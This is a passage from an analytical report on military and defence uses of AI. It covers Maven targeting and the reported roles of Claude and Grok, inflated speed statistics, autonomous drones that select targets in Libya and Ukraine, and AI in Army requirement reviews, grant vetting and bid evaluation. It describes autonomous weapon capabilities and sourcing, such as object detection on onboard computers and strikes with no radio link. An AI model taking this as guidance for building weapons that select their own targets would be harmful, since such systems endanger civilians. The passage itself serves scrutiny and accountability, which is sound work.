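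Both descriptions could be true. If a summary of 500 reports mentions six sites, much of the selection needed for a target list is already done, even if nobody asked for one. The reporting does not establish how often officers asked Claude for a ranking, or how often they followed it. CBS News could not verify whether anyone had used Claude in the Minab strike.

The Department later credited a different model. The Debrief reported in June 2026 that Stanley, in the sworn declaration about 2,000 targets in 96 hours, called the result a testament to the efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model", a version of xAI's chatbot. This is hard to reconcile with CBS News's March report that Claude was the only large AI model operating on the Department's classified systems at that point. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that Claude powered the system before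 the Department turned to other suppliers.

The quoted passage does not give the dates of the 96 hours. Claude is the more likely model if they were the first four days, but Grok may have been running if they came late in the campaign. The government submitted the declaration to support its side in a lawsuit, so it had a reason to emphasise Grok's value. The Department had begun to remove Claude after a dispute over limits on its use. By October, Maven's models included ones from xAI and OpenAI, according to Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar.

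### Counting targets

The published figures for Maven's speed count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **About 1,000 a day, or 5,000 with language models** | Targets the system can "process" | Manson, in GZERO Media |
| **About 1,000 a day** | Potential targets processed in Iran, most of them then struck | Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, in CBS News |
| **More than 1,000 in 24 hours** | Targets struck on the first day in Iran | CSIS |
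| **2,000 in 96 hours** | Targets struck in Iran | Stanley, in The Debrief |
| **More than 13,000 in 38 days** | Targets struck in Iran | White House, in Klare |
| **1,000 an hour** | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target, as a goal | Probasco |

An anonymous NGA official gave Manson the same multiples, a tenfold gain in speed from image recognition and another fivefold gain from language models. The figure of 5,000 is a capacity, and American forces struck far fewer targets in Iran, about 340 a day over 38 days. That is well below even the capacity with image recognition alone, so something other than processing speed must have limited the strikes, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or the number of targets worth attacking. Extra capacity would not necessarily lead to more strikes, and staff could in principle use it to reject more candidates.

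The first day in Iran is weak evidence of how quickly Maven can produce targets, because planners can prepare an opening attack long in advance. CSIS calls 1,000 strikes in a day a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven, but Manson says the number was "not exclusively down to AI". In 2024, a senior targeting officer gave Manson a better indication of the time available for checking. He said Maven let him decide on 80 targets an hour instead of 30, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes.

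The most famous comparison is Probasco's report that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Later versions of the claim are slightly stronger. Whitworth said in 2025 that the team had managed to "match and even exceed" the earlier cell, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) wrote in *Beyond Targeting* that 20 people had accomplished "targeting work that had required 2,000 personnel". All three claims go back to the same exercises, so they are not separate findings.

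The exercises show that a small team with Maven can move targets through the process very quickly, but not that 20 people could have replaced the 2,000 in Iraq, where the enemy was real and a mistake could kill civilians. Part of the corps' gain also came from two decades of progress in computers, satellites and communications rather than from AI.

Sankar, who works for the company that sells the system, has claimed an even larger gain. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas in Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, those numbers mean that each person's output rose at least 1,200-fold, far more than the hundredfold gain in the comparison with the 2003 cell.

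Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of military AI, objects to treating speed as an achievement. In AI Now Institute's *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks*, Khlaaf calls it "a cover for indiscriminate targeting", given how inaccurate the models are. Whether that is fair depends on error rates, which none of the figures in the table measures. But Khlaaf is right that if two systems have the same high error rate, the faster one is worse because it makes more mistakes per day.

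### The Gospel and Asgard

The Gospel is Israel's system for nominating buildings as targets. Much less is public about how it works than about how Maven works. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group it with Maven and Lavender as systems that combine data, software and AI to support military decisions, but say the systems differ substantially.

The Gospel's reputation for speed comes largely from a 2023 interview with Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. Kochavi said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the war of May 2021 a new "machine" produced 100 a day, about half of which the military attacked. At that rate, the 11-day war would have yielded 1,100 targets, which would have taken 22 years to produce at the old rate.

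Kochavi's comparison is good evidence that Israel had largely overcome a shortage of targets, but much weaker evidence about the software. He was describing a targeting directorate with hundreds of staff as well as its AI tools, and comparing a war with ordinary years, when analysts had less reason to hurry. The targets may also have differed. At fifty a year, analysts had time to study each building closely, and the new list might have included buildings that the old one would have left out. Even if the software accounted for only a tenth of the increase, that would still be a 73-fold increase, but Kochavi's numbers don't show how many of the 100 daily targets were correct.

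Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) quotes a former Israeli intelligence officer who told +972 that the Gospel made possible a "mass assassination factory". The article is mainly about Asgard, a British programme to help the army find and strike targets faster and at greater range. In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies, including Anduril and the German firm Helsing, that will develop software for Asgard over four years. The ministry has put the programme's funding at more than £1 billion.

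The contracts focus on the "decide" stage, between sensing a target and attacking it. The ministry describes the software as decision support and promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, calls the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The promise does not specify what the person must do or how much time they must have to do it.

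### Intelligence that no human has touched

In all of these systems, a person is supposed to look at the output before anyone attacks. At an earlier stage, the NGA sends out some intelligence that no analyst has handled. In June 2025 Whitworth told a conference that the agency now labelled these products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, he said that "no human hands" took part in labelling them or sending them out.

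Whitworth called the products "100 percent machine-generated" and wanted commanders, the Secretary of Defense and the President to know what they were reading. The label, which software fills in, also has a grid showing whether a machine analysed the image, sent out the product, or both. If software only sends out an analyst's finding, a person has already examined the image, but if it also did the analysis, the commander may be the first person to question it, probably without the training to read the image.

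Whitworth did not propose extending this to attacks. He named targeting, warning and safe navigation as areas where a human may need to double-check the model. But a commander who receives an unreviewed report that a launcher has moved may well act on it, even if the report was meant only as background.

A later version of the plan, from September 2025, called for Maven to start sending fully machine-generated intelligence to commanders by June 2026. Whitworth was already describing this practice in the present tense a year earlier, so June 2026 cannot have been its start. The date may have referred to a new stage using language models, but there appears to be no public confirmation that such a stage began on time.

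The NGA's statements from May 2026 point to wider use of AI but don't settle the question. Whitworth's successor, Bredenkamp, promised a plan to make the NGA an "AI first organization" that uses AI across the intelligence cycle (Breaking Defense, *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT*, 2026). Later that month, another NGA official, Markham, described a more traditional arrangement in which AI gets information to analysts in minutes instead of hours, and the information then goes to decision-makers (ISS Tracker, *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*).

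## Weapons that select a target after activation

Autonomous weapon systems can attack an object that no person has looked at, whereas an unreviewed intelligence report still has to reach a commander before anyone attacks.

### What people fix in advance

People choose the type of target, the area and how long the weapon may operate, but the weapon determines which object it attacks and when. In the strict sense, a weapon selects its own target if no person picked out the particular object before the attack. A cruise missile that flies to the coordinates of a bridge does not meet this definition, even if nobody can contact it for two hours, because a person chose the bridge.

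The more objects in the search area fit the target description, the more the weapon decides. Suppose an officer sends a munition to look for radars in a square 10 km on each side that contains one radar. The munition will attack that radar or nothing, so the officer has practically chosen it. At the same density, a square 50 km on each side would contain 25 radars, and one of them might belong to an airport.

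For targets that move, a longer search has a similar effect. If 30 trucks an hour drive into an area, a weapon that spends half an hour searching for trucks may encounter 15 that were not there when the officer last checked. Over four hours, it may encounter 120.

The type of target is harder to specify than the area or the time, because it depends on the software. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that older systems run on fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why a system fired. With a trained model, the officer chooses only a word, such as "truck". The pictures in the training data determine what the software classifies as a truck, and the officer has no written rule to read.

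### Four kinds of weapon

| Weapon | What people fix | What the weapon settles |
|---|---|---|
| **Close-in defence** | The kind of incoming object, the zone around a ship or base, and when automatic fire is on | Which object to shoot, and when |
| **Anti-radar loitering munition** | The kind of radar signal, the search area and the search time | Which radar to attack, and when |
| **Drone that finishes an attack** | The particular object | The last part of the flight |
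| **Drone that searches for targets** | A route or area, and the categories in the software | Which vehicle, structure or person to attack |

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends warships at close range. A missile can arrive too quickly for a sailor to approve each shot, so the crew can let the gun fire automatically. Civilian aircraft rarely fly towards a warship as fast as a missile, so this type of target is unusually safe to fire on automatically, and the crew can switch the gun off. Air defences still make mistakes, as when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

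An anti-radar loitering munition, such as Israel's Harpy, circles over an area until it picks up a radar's transmissions, and then dives into the radar. Different radars transmit differently, so "this kind of air-defence radar" is a much clearer category than "fighter". But the signal doesn't show what is nearby, so the people who launch the munition have to find out beforehand whether the enemy has parked the radar beside a clinic.

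Drones that finish an attack on a target the operator has chosen fall outside the strict case. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood. The operator locks on to a target in the video, and the software steers the drone into it even if jamming cuts the radio link. The standard software follows a moving patch of the image that stands out from the background, without identifying what it is. If a bus passed in front of a tank, the drone might follow the bus, but that would be a tracking error, not a choice of target.

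This kind of guidance has spread because it helps drones hit their targets. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) cites another CSIS study, which found that the guidance raised the hit rate of small Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. One or two drones can now often do a job that used to take eight or nine.

A drone that searches for its own targets can use much the same camera and airframe as one whose operator chooses the target. The two differ mainly in software, so it is difficult to tell from outside whether anyone has used the first kind in combat.

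### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim of an unsupervised attack comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. In 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. According to the panel, operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link.

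Because the panel wrote "or", it is unclear which attacks involved ordinary armed drones, which people fly by remote control, and which involved autonomous weapons. Even the Kargu-2 can be flown by hand or left to steer itself, according to an analysis from The Verge that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints in its casebook. The panel describes what the weapons were programmed to do, but gives no date, place or wreckage for an attack in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target.

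The panel also does not establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted soon after the story spread. The panel's line about "significant casualties" follows a mention of Pantsir air-defence systems and continues "even when used in a passive electro-optical role", which makes sense only for the Pantsirs. The Verge's analysis instead took the line to refer to Haftar's troops.

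The panel does support a smaller claim, that Turkey sent Kargu-2s to Libya. Its table of embargo violations dates the discovery to 27 May 2020 and cites an annex containing an infographic about the weapon. The panel needed to show only that the weapon was sent, because sending it broke the embargo regardless of the mode in which it was used. The same table lists a Harpy, which undisputedly can choose a radar to attack by itself.

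### Russian drones with no radio link

Manufacturers' claims are the weakest evidence about Russian drones. The drone maker Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no sign that it had ever fielded one. ZALA Aero makes the Lancet, a loitering munition with software that guides the final approach. The company has reported that the Lancet hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

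In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets", as quoted in Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) repeated the claim only with attribution to Ukraine.

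Caution was warranted because, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*, operators could also fly the V2U by hand over a Ukrainian mobile network. At about the same time, the Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

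Wreckage from later that year is stronger evidence. CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile modems, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other way to communicate. Nobody could have steered the later ones. This does not prove that they chose their targets, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a modem. The onboard computer isn't proof either, since the V2U also uses it to navigate, by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the ground.

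According to CSIS, Russia's V2U drone reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a neural network that detects objects in images. A drone that only flies to a fixed point would have little need for this software. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat, which seems about right.

In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a decision by the group of drones, but a person may have been steering them, since V2Us intercepted in the next two months still had modems.

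### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is a strike on 6 July 2026 that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. Kramer (2026) reported it for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The drone was apparently a Molniya with more advanced software than the standard version.

Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of Kramer's report, recounts the strike as Ukrainian officials and drone experts described it. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, it chose the exact object to hit, most likely some propane tanks, because its training had included similar tanks. It struck a wall and exploded. One of the dead was Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student.

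Investigators found no control antenna in the drone's wreckage, but they did find images of the terrain and a small Nvidia computer, which Nvidia confirmed was its product (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026). The object-recognition software was unencrypted, and investigators could read it (Katola, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, 2026).

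Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. Bondar described the Nvidia module as the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but the readable code is surely better proof, because the module can run navigation software just as well as software that picks targets. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware in 2025 that it sells these modules to students and start-ups (*Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*). They are not sold in Russia, but buyers can get them through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*).

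The evidence comes mainly from one side in the war, but it consists of physical parts and code that outside experts could examine. The least certain detail is that the drone was aiming for propane tanks, which investigators had to infer from its software because it hit a wall instead.

Even if they are right, the drone selected only among the objects at one petrol station. People had already chosen the station, and that decision put the civilians there in danger. A pilot aiming at the same tanks could have killed the same three people, but might also have seen them and turned away.

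### A Ukrainian test near Bakhmut

Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist in June 2026 about a test attack some two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. According to Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, ten quadcopters flew to a set area, switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever they found. They had no radio link and sent back no video. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found what Kokhanovskyi called "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

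If this is true, it is a much clearer case of a weapon selecting people than Libya or Zaporizhzhia. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) includes the same caveat. Nobody has published footage, and the quadcopters' part in the deaths is inferred from what the piloted drones showed afterwards. Artillery or another drone could have killed the soldiers, since this was a front line during a counter-attack. Kokhanovskyi also sells drones and could profit from an impressive story, but in telling it he admitted to a test that Ukraine's rules would now effectively forbid, which makes a sales motive less likely.

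Kokhanovskyi described a single test, so the story does not show that Ukraine uses such weapons routinely. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that his unit does not use drones that choose and attack targets without an operator. The CSIS study that The Decoder cites also found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that finds, selects and attacks targets by itself.

Better evidence may be hard to get. Removing the radio link protects a drone from jamming, but it also removes the video that would show what the drone attacked. Investigators then have to rely on wreckage, which may be limited because the drone explodes when it works as intended.

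### Five hundred coordinates or one radar

Suppose one officer approves a list of 500 coordinates produced by software, and missiles strike all of them. Another officer launches a single anti-radar munition, which finds a radar and destroys it. Under the US directive's definition, only the second officer has used an autonomous weapon, because the first officer's missiles go where a person sent them. But the first officer may have exercised less judgement about the targets.

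If the first officer signs the list of 500 targets after ten minutes, the officer has spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Coordinates also don't show what is at a location. The officer has therefore judged the software, or the staff who run it, without assessing the targets themselves.

The second officer has not seen the radar either, but may know a good deal about it. Suppose the munition will attack only a radar that transmits a signal used solely by the enemy's air defences, inside a small area that staff surveyed that morning, within the next hour. Those facts will be true of whichever radar it attacks, provided that its sensor works and the survey was right. The munition also responds to a signal present at the time, whereas a launcher on the list may have driven away since the software recorded its position.

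The first officer had an advantage because they could have opened any of the 500 files and crossed out a target, while the second cannot reject the radar that the munition finds. But this option adds judgement only if the officer uses it. Spending five minutes on each file would take almost 42 hours. An officer, or more plausibly a team, who did that work would know more about each target than the second officer. The second officer also exercises less judgement if the search covers a whole province, or if the munition accepts signals that civilian radars transmit too.

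In this case, with a quick signature and a narrow search, the autonomous weapon involves more human judgement about the target, but that doesn't show which attack is more dangerous. If one in ten entries on the list is wrong, the first officer has approved 50 mistaken strikes. A careful team that caught half of them would still let 25 through, while the single munition can hit at most one wrong radar.

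## Scoring defence requirements, bids and research grants

Officials who buy weapons and services also approve lists that software helped draw up. The US Army has published numbers for one example, its review of old requirements.

### The Army's review of requirements

The Army calls the review CORA, for Continuous Objectives Requirements Analysis. The name is also the reverse of AROC, the initials of the council that approves new requirements. An Army spokesperson gave Breaking Defense these figures in October 2025.

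| Group | Requirements |
|---|---|
| **All those the Army inspected with an AI tool** | 3,577 |
| **Inactive** | 1,500 |
| **Active** | 2,077 |
| **Active ones that senior leaders chose for removal** | 516 |
| **Removals already official** | 215 |
| **Removals under review that month** | 130 |

Senior leaders, not the software, chose the 516. But Joe Welch, the official who described the review, conceded that "anyone's understanding of 2,000 active requirements is limited at best", so the leaders probably relied heavily on what the software showed them. It is unclear how many of the 516 the software first suggested.

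In the summer of 2025 the Army's secretary also gave the leaders a quota, challenging them to cut the active requirements by a third, or about 692. Welch said they had done so, although 516 is only a quarter of the total and 215 is a tenth. A quota has the same drawback as the cut line on a target list, because it fixes how many items are cut regardless of their value. If only a fifth of the requirements are obsolete, the Army can meet the quota only by dropping some that it needs.

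Owners who schedule a review within the 30-day limit have up to 180 days to complete it, which is enough time for a serious examination. Letting the other requirements lapse makes sense if the owners of needed ones nearly always respond. Suppose 36 of the 516 are still needed. If nine in ten owners of unneeded requirements and one in ten owners of needed ones don't respond, about 436 requirements will lapse, only four of them by mistake. But if half the owners of needed requirements miss the notice, perhaps because their offices have moved or closed, the Army will lose 18 needed requirements.

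Owners' silence is still better evidence of whether a requirement is needed than their objections are. Owners have a reason to defend any requirement that justifies their staff and budget, so the Army would learn little from a rule that kept every requirement somebody defended.

The Army sometimes removes a requirement but keeps the capability. For example, it merged a separate requirement for software that directs artillery fire into a broader document for its new command network. Welch said that in such cases the Army still wants the capability but is "not going to buy it that way". The 215 removals therefore overstate how many capabilities the Army has given up.

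Mistakes may be most likely to go unnoticed among the 1,500 inactive requirements, which have attracted less attention. The spokesperson described the owners' right to object as part of the process for active requirements. A person is supposed to make the final assessment, as Defense News reported, but an old document may have no owner left to correct a hasty reading. The Army could check for mistakes with little work by having experts read 100 of the 1,500, picked at random. If they found none, the Army could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the group, or 45 requirements, were wrongly labelled.

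### Budget plans in minutes

The Army also wants software to speed up budget planning, since requirements that survive the review still need money. Budget planning is one of three parts of Project ARIA, which grew out of an exercise that Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll held in 2025 with executives from about 20 companies. According to Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force*, a group called Team Gray is building tools that let leaders ask "what if" questions, such as how a change in the number of soldiers would affect the munitions the Army can buy. Staff now do this analysis by hand, which can take weeks.

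David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy under secretary, described a case in which the Army wanted to know what it was doing and spending at a site in Africa, to help it decide about bases. Three resource managers took about two weeks to collect the information, while the AI tool took a few minutes. Fitzgerald said the results were very similar and the tool's were "probably a little more accurate".

This is a single comparison from an official promoting the project, and Fitzgerald did not explain how the Army judged accuracy. Where the two results differed, somebody would have had to check the records to see which was right. Still, software ought to be good at collecting facts from databases, and staff can check the result.

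Answers to "what if" questions are harder to check because they depend on assumptions. If 10,000 extra soldiers cost $1 billion a year and the budget is fixed, the Army has to cut $1 billion elsewhere. The answer will be alarming if the tool takes it all from munitions, but reassuring if it spreads the cut across the whole budget. A leader who sees only the answer may not realise that the tool has, in effect, chosen where to cut. Fitzgerald also said that officials can see where money goes but often not why. Better software will not recover those reasons if nobody recorded them.

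The largest savings that Fitzgerald cited come from retiring 33 old business systems and merging another 12, which the Army is doing to give AI access to its data. It expects to save close to $100 million in the 2026 fiscal year and about $70 million in 2027.

### Screening researchers for foreign ties

The Department of Defense funds university research and is supposed to check whether the researchers have troubling ties to foreign governments, especially China's. Military Times reported in 2026 that the Department's inspector general had found a staff of two overseeing more than 27,000 awards. If they did nothing else for a year, they would have about nine minutes for each award.

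In January 2026 the Department told its Chief Digital and AI Office to identify tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring" and to set up a common database of grants. An order to find tools does not show that software has screened anyone yet.

Software could make human review more realistic. Suppose 1% of the awards, or 270, involve a tie that matters, and a tool finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag about 1,580 awards, only 243 of them correctly, but the two overseers would have about two and a half hours for each flagged award instead of nine minutes. The tool would miss 27 cases, which would get no review, though the overseers might have missed them anyway with nine minutes per award.

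The result depends on which documents the software has. In the inspector general's sample, about 80% of Air Force transactions lacked documents that can reveal a conflict of interest. Software cannot check a missing form against a blacklist. If it instead flagged every award with a missing form, it would flag most of the Air Force's awards.

Officials may also be tempted to score researchers on what is easy to count, such as the co-authors recorded in databases, but the rules do not let the Department refuse money just because a researcher has a co-author in China. A House committee used AI tools for part of a September 2025 report, which alleged that the Department had subsidised 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. University representatives found mistakes in the report. It named a Chinese state laboratory as the sponsor of nine papers when the laboratory had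 supported only one, which had no American authors or federal money. It also treated a Chinese author's paper as funded by the Department because the paper cited work that the US military had funded.

Two errors do not establish an error rate for 1,400 papers, and people have made the same kind of mistake without software. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities pointed to the China Initiative, in which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and then dropped nearly all the charges. Investigators had sometimes mistaken co-authorship for direct contact, or an old affiliation for a current one. Smith worries that software trained on the same records will repeat those errors.

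Even supporters of automation want to limit its role. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who campaigns for tighter research security, would let AI compare the names on disclosure forms with lists of banned organisations, and have people inspect the results. The Department says its tools will "augment human expertise" but will not disclose its criteria or how it weighs them. Publishing the criteria could help people with something to hide avoid being flagged. But without them, a researcher who loses a grant may have no way to discover that the software mistook a former employer for a current one.

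### The White Sands contract

A company that loses a contract can get much more information. The Army chose Southwest Range Services over TRAX International for a contract of about $450 million for support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. An evaluation board listed the strengths and weaknesses of each bid, and a more senior official, the source selection authority, picked the winner. The winning bid cost $29.4 million more than TRAX's, so the Army needed to believe it was better.

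TRAX first protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, which also rules on disputed contract awards. GAO denied the protest in May 2026. It agreed that the Army had mistakenly assigned TRAX a weakness but called this a "harmless error" that had not hurt its chances, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026). GAO also rejected TRAX's complaint about the Army's inquiry into a possible conflict of interest, as Bloomberg Tax's *Southwest Range Keeps $449 Million Army Missile Testing Award* (2026) reports.

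TRAX then took the case to the US Court of Federal Claims. It alleged that the mistaken weakness looked like "a classic AI hallucination", with invented references to its proposal that nobody on the board had checked. The Army said that the source selection authority had not used AI. TRAX replied that this official had simply adopted the board's findings, and that the Army refused to say whether the board had used AI.

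The court's decision, which became public on 22 September 2026, answered part of that question. National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny* recounts that an Army analyst had run three bids through an AI platform called FAST TRACK, supposedly to test it for future competitions. The government first told the court that the board had seen only one of the three resulting reports and had found it "not useable". It later emerged that the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range had also gone to the contracting officer and two board members.

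The whole board had seen the AI report on the third bidder. The court found that several passages in the board's official evaluation of that bidder were nearly identical, sentence for sentence, to that report. Most likely, somebody copied them from the report, although the board had dismissed the AI tool as unreliable.

TRAX still lost. The official evaluations of TRAX and Southwest Range had little in common with the AI reports on them, and TRAX could not trace any error to AI. This makes the alleged hallucination less likely. If the FAST TRACK report had contained the invented weakness, TRAX could presumably have pointed to it once the report was in the record. The Army did make a mistake about TRAX's bid, but a person may have made it without using AI.

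The decision still matters for later cases because the court ruled that AI reports belong in the official record if the evaluators considered them, even if the evaluators say they did not rely on them. A losing bidder can then compare those reports with the official evaluation. Without TRAX's lawsuit, the third bidder might never have learned how closely the official evaluation of its bid matched the AI-generated one.

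On 5 October the court asked for more information about the government's sworn statements, according to National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail*. Three days later, Lyskawa (2026) reported in *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions* that a judge of the same court had ordered four government attorneys to explain why they should not be sanctioned for misrepresenting how the Army used AI to evaluate bids. The facts match TRAX's case, so the report is almost certainly about that case.

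### Proving that a machine did it

The contractor Salient CRGT offered to do cloud computing work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency for $550 million, but the agency gave Omni Fed a $472 million order instead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Omni Fed to Proceed With $472 Million IT Order From DOD Agency* (2026). Salient protested, alleging that the agency had improperly relied on AI in place of its own evaluators. GAO treated that allegation as abandoned and denied the protest in January 2026 without deciding whether the allegation was true.

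The law firm Burr & Forman suspects that Salient dropped the argument because it lacked the information to support it. The firm's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* describes a competition in which that lack of information would be an even bigger problem. US Special Operations Command told bidders that it might use AI to summarise their proposals and highlight strengths, weaknesses and risks. It promised that people would make all the final judgements, but disclosed that the system does not save its reports. The court in TRAX's case could compare the AI's sentences with the board's because the reports still existed. If an agency does not save the reports, a bidder cannot make that comparison, and the ruling about the official record is of little use.

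No federal purchasing rule deals specifically with AI in bid evaluation, but the general rules require the source selection authority to exercise "independent judgment" and document the decision. Ira Rushing, a lawyer who spoke to Federal News Network, argues that agencies must therefore be able to prove that a person meaningfully reviewed any AI output. The law may be heading that way, but in TRAX's case the court held that possible AI use was no reason to trust the Army's findings less, and it left TRAX to show that AI had caused an error.

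Separate rules cover "high-impact" AI. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget applies the term to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its effects, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. David Timm, a partner at Burr & Forman, is concerned that few civilian agencies report AI in bid evaluation as high-impact. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*, Timm infers that the agencies have either not taken these precautions or not disclosed them.

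These rules probably cover ordinary defence purchasing. The memorandum exempts national security systems, but federal law does not count routine business software as such a system, and a program that rates bids for range services looks like business software. It is less clear whether bid evaluation is "high-impact", since losing a contract rarely endangers anyone's safety. An agency that leaves all final judgements to people can also argue that the AI's output was not a principal basis for the award, even if those people appear to have used the AI's sentences, as in the evaluation of the third bidder at White Sands.

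### One missile and 240 answers

Lawsuits show whether officials used AI, but not whether its judgement is good. Last (2026) tested that judgement in a Naval Postgraduate School study, *Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning*. Last gave eight AI models the facts of the Joint Common Missile, an American programme that ended in 2004, and asked them to plan it, then compared their 240 answers with those of 31 acquisition professionals.

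An important choice was whether to develop the whole missile in a single step or add capabilities in increments. The AI models chose the single step in 96% of runs (about 230). The original programme, which the Department cancelled, had used the same strategy. Of the 31 professionals, 24 (77%) chose incremental approaches like the one used for the missile's successful successor.

Last had asked whether AI could reduce human bias in planning. On this evidence it does not, because the models showed optimism bias, anchoring (staying too close to a figure already on the page), confirmation bias and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long work will take) at least as often as the professionals did.

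The models also agreed with each other far more than the professionals did. Last measured this with entropy, −∑ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers that went to each strategy. Entropy is zero if everyone gives the same answer and highest if the answers are spread evenly. The professionals' entropy was 97% of the maximum, and the models' was close to zero. This matters if many offices use similar models. Of 31 offices planning a programme like this one, about seven would take the single-step route if they chose as the professionals did, and about 30 would if they all accepted a model's answer.

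The study has serious limits, and Last calls its results preliminary. It covers one missile, and models that did badly on it might do well on a ship or a payroll system. The 240 runs came from only eight models, and each model usually repeated its own answer, so eight is a better guide to the sample size than 240. Last found that one model, Claude Sonnet, was a statistical outlier, so the choice of model matters, and the wording of the prompt may too. Newer models might choose differently.

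The human side of the comparison is also imperfect. The professionals answered as individuals in an educational or research setting, without the pressure from superiors, politicians and contractors they would face in a real programme. Some may have known that the missile was cancelled. The cancellation does not prove that the single-step strategy was wrong, since programmes can be cancelled for other reasons, such as tight budgets. The most secure finding is that the models' answers varied little, because this does not depend on which strategy was right.

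Last recommends that AI support the decision instead of making it, within a framework that requires the AI to point out where independent estimates of cost and schedule differ from the programme's own. That seems sensible, but the study did not show that people using AI this way would plan better than people without it.

### GPT-4 as a first reader

An earlier test at the same school was closer to scoring in the strict sense. Tores (2024), in *Evaluating SBIR Proposals*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score proposals from small businesses seeking research money from the Department. First awards in this programme are typically $50,000 to $250,000. Human evaluators had already scored the proposals, and Tores wanted to know whether GPT-4 could sort them into "competitive" and "noncompetitive" well enough that people would need to read only the competitive ones in detail.

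Tores tried three prompts and, for each, used a confusion matrix to show how often GPT-4 agreed with the human evaluators. This is the same kind of four-cell table as the one for the 1,000 military and civilian vehicles, with "competitive" in place of "military". Tores concluded that the method had "vast potential" but was not reliable enough to use. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this conclusion is weak evidence of what current models can do.

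The two kinds of error in such a table have very different consequences. An evaluator loses an hour or two reading a weak proposal that the software wrongly labels competitive, but nobody closely reads a strong proposal that it wrongly labels noncompetitive. Suppose 40 of 200 proposals are strong, and the software forwards 60 to the evaluators, including 36 of the strong ones. The evaluators read 70% fewer proposals, but four strong ones are eliminated without proper human review.

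The human scores are also an imperfect standard. Tores describes the evaluators as rushed, inconsistent and uneven in expertise, which is why a tool seemed worth trying. GPT-4 may sometimes have been right when it disagreed with them. A fairer test would have several experts read each disputed proposal without knowing which verdict came from the software.

### Errors that leave nothing to investigate

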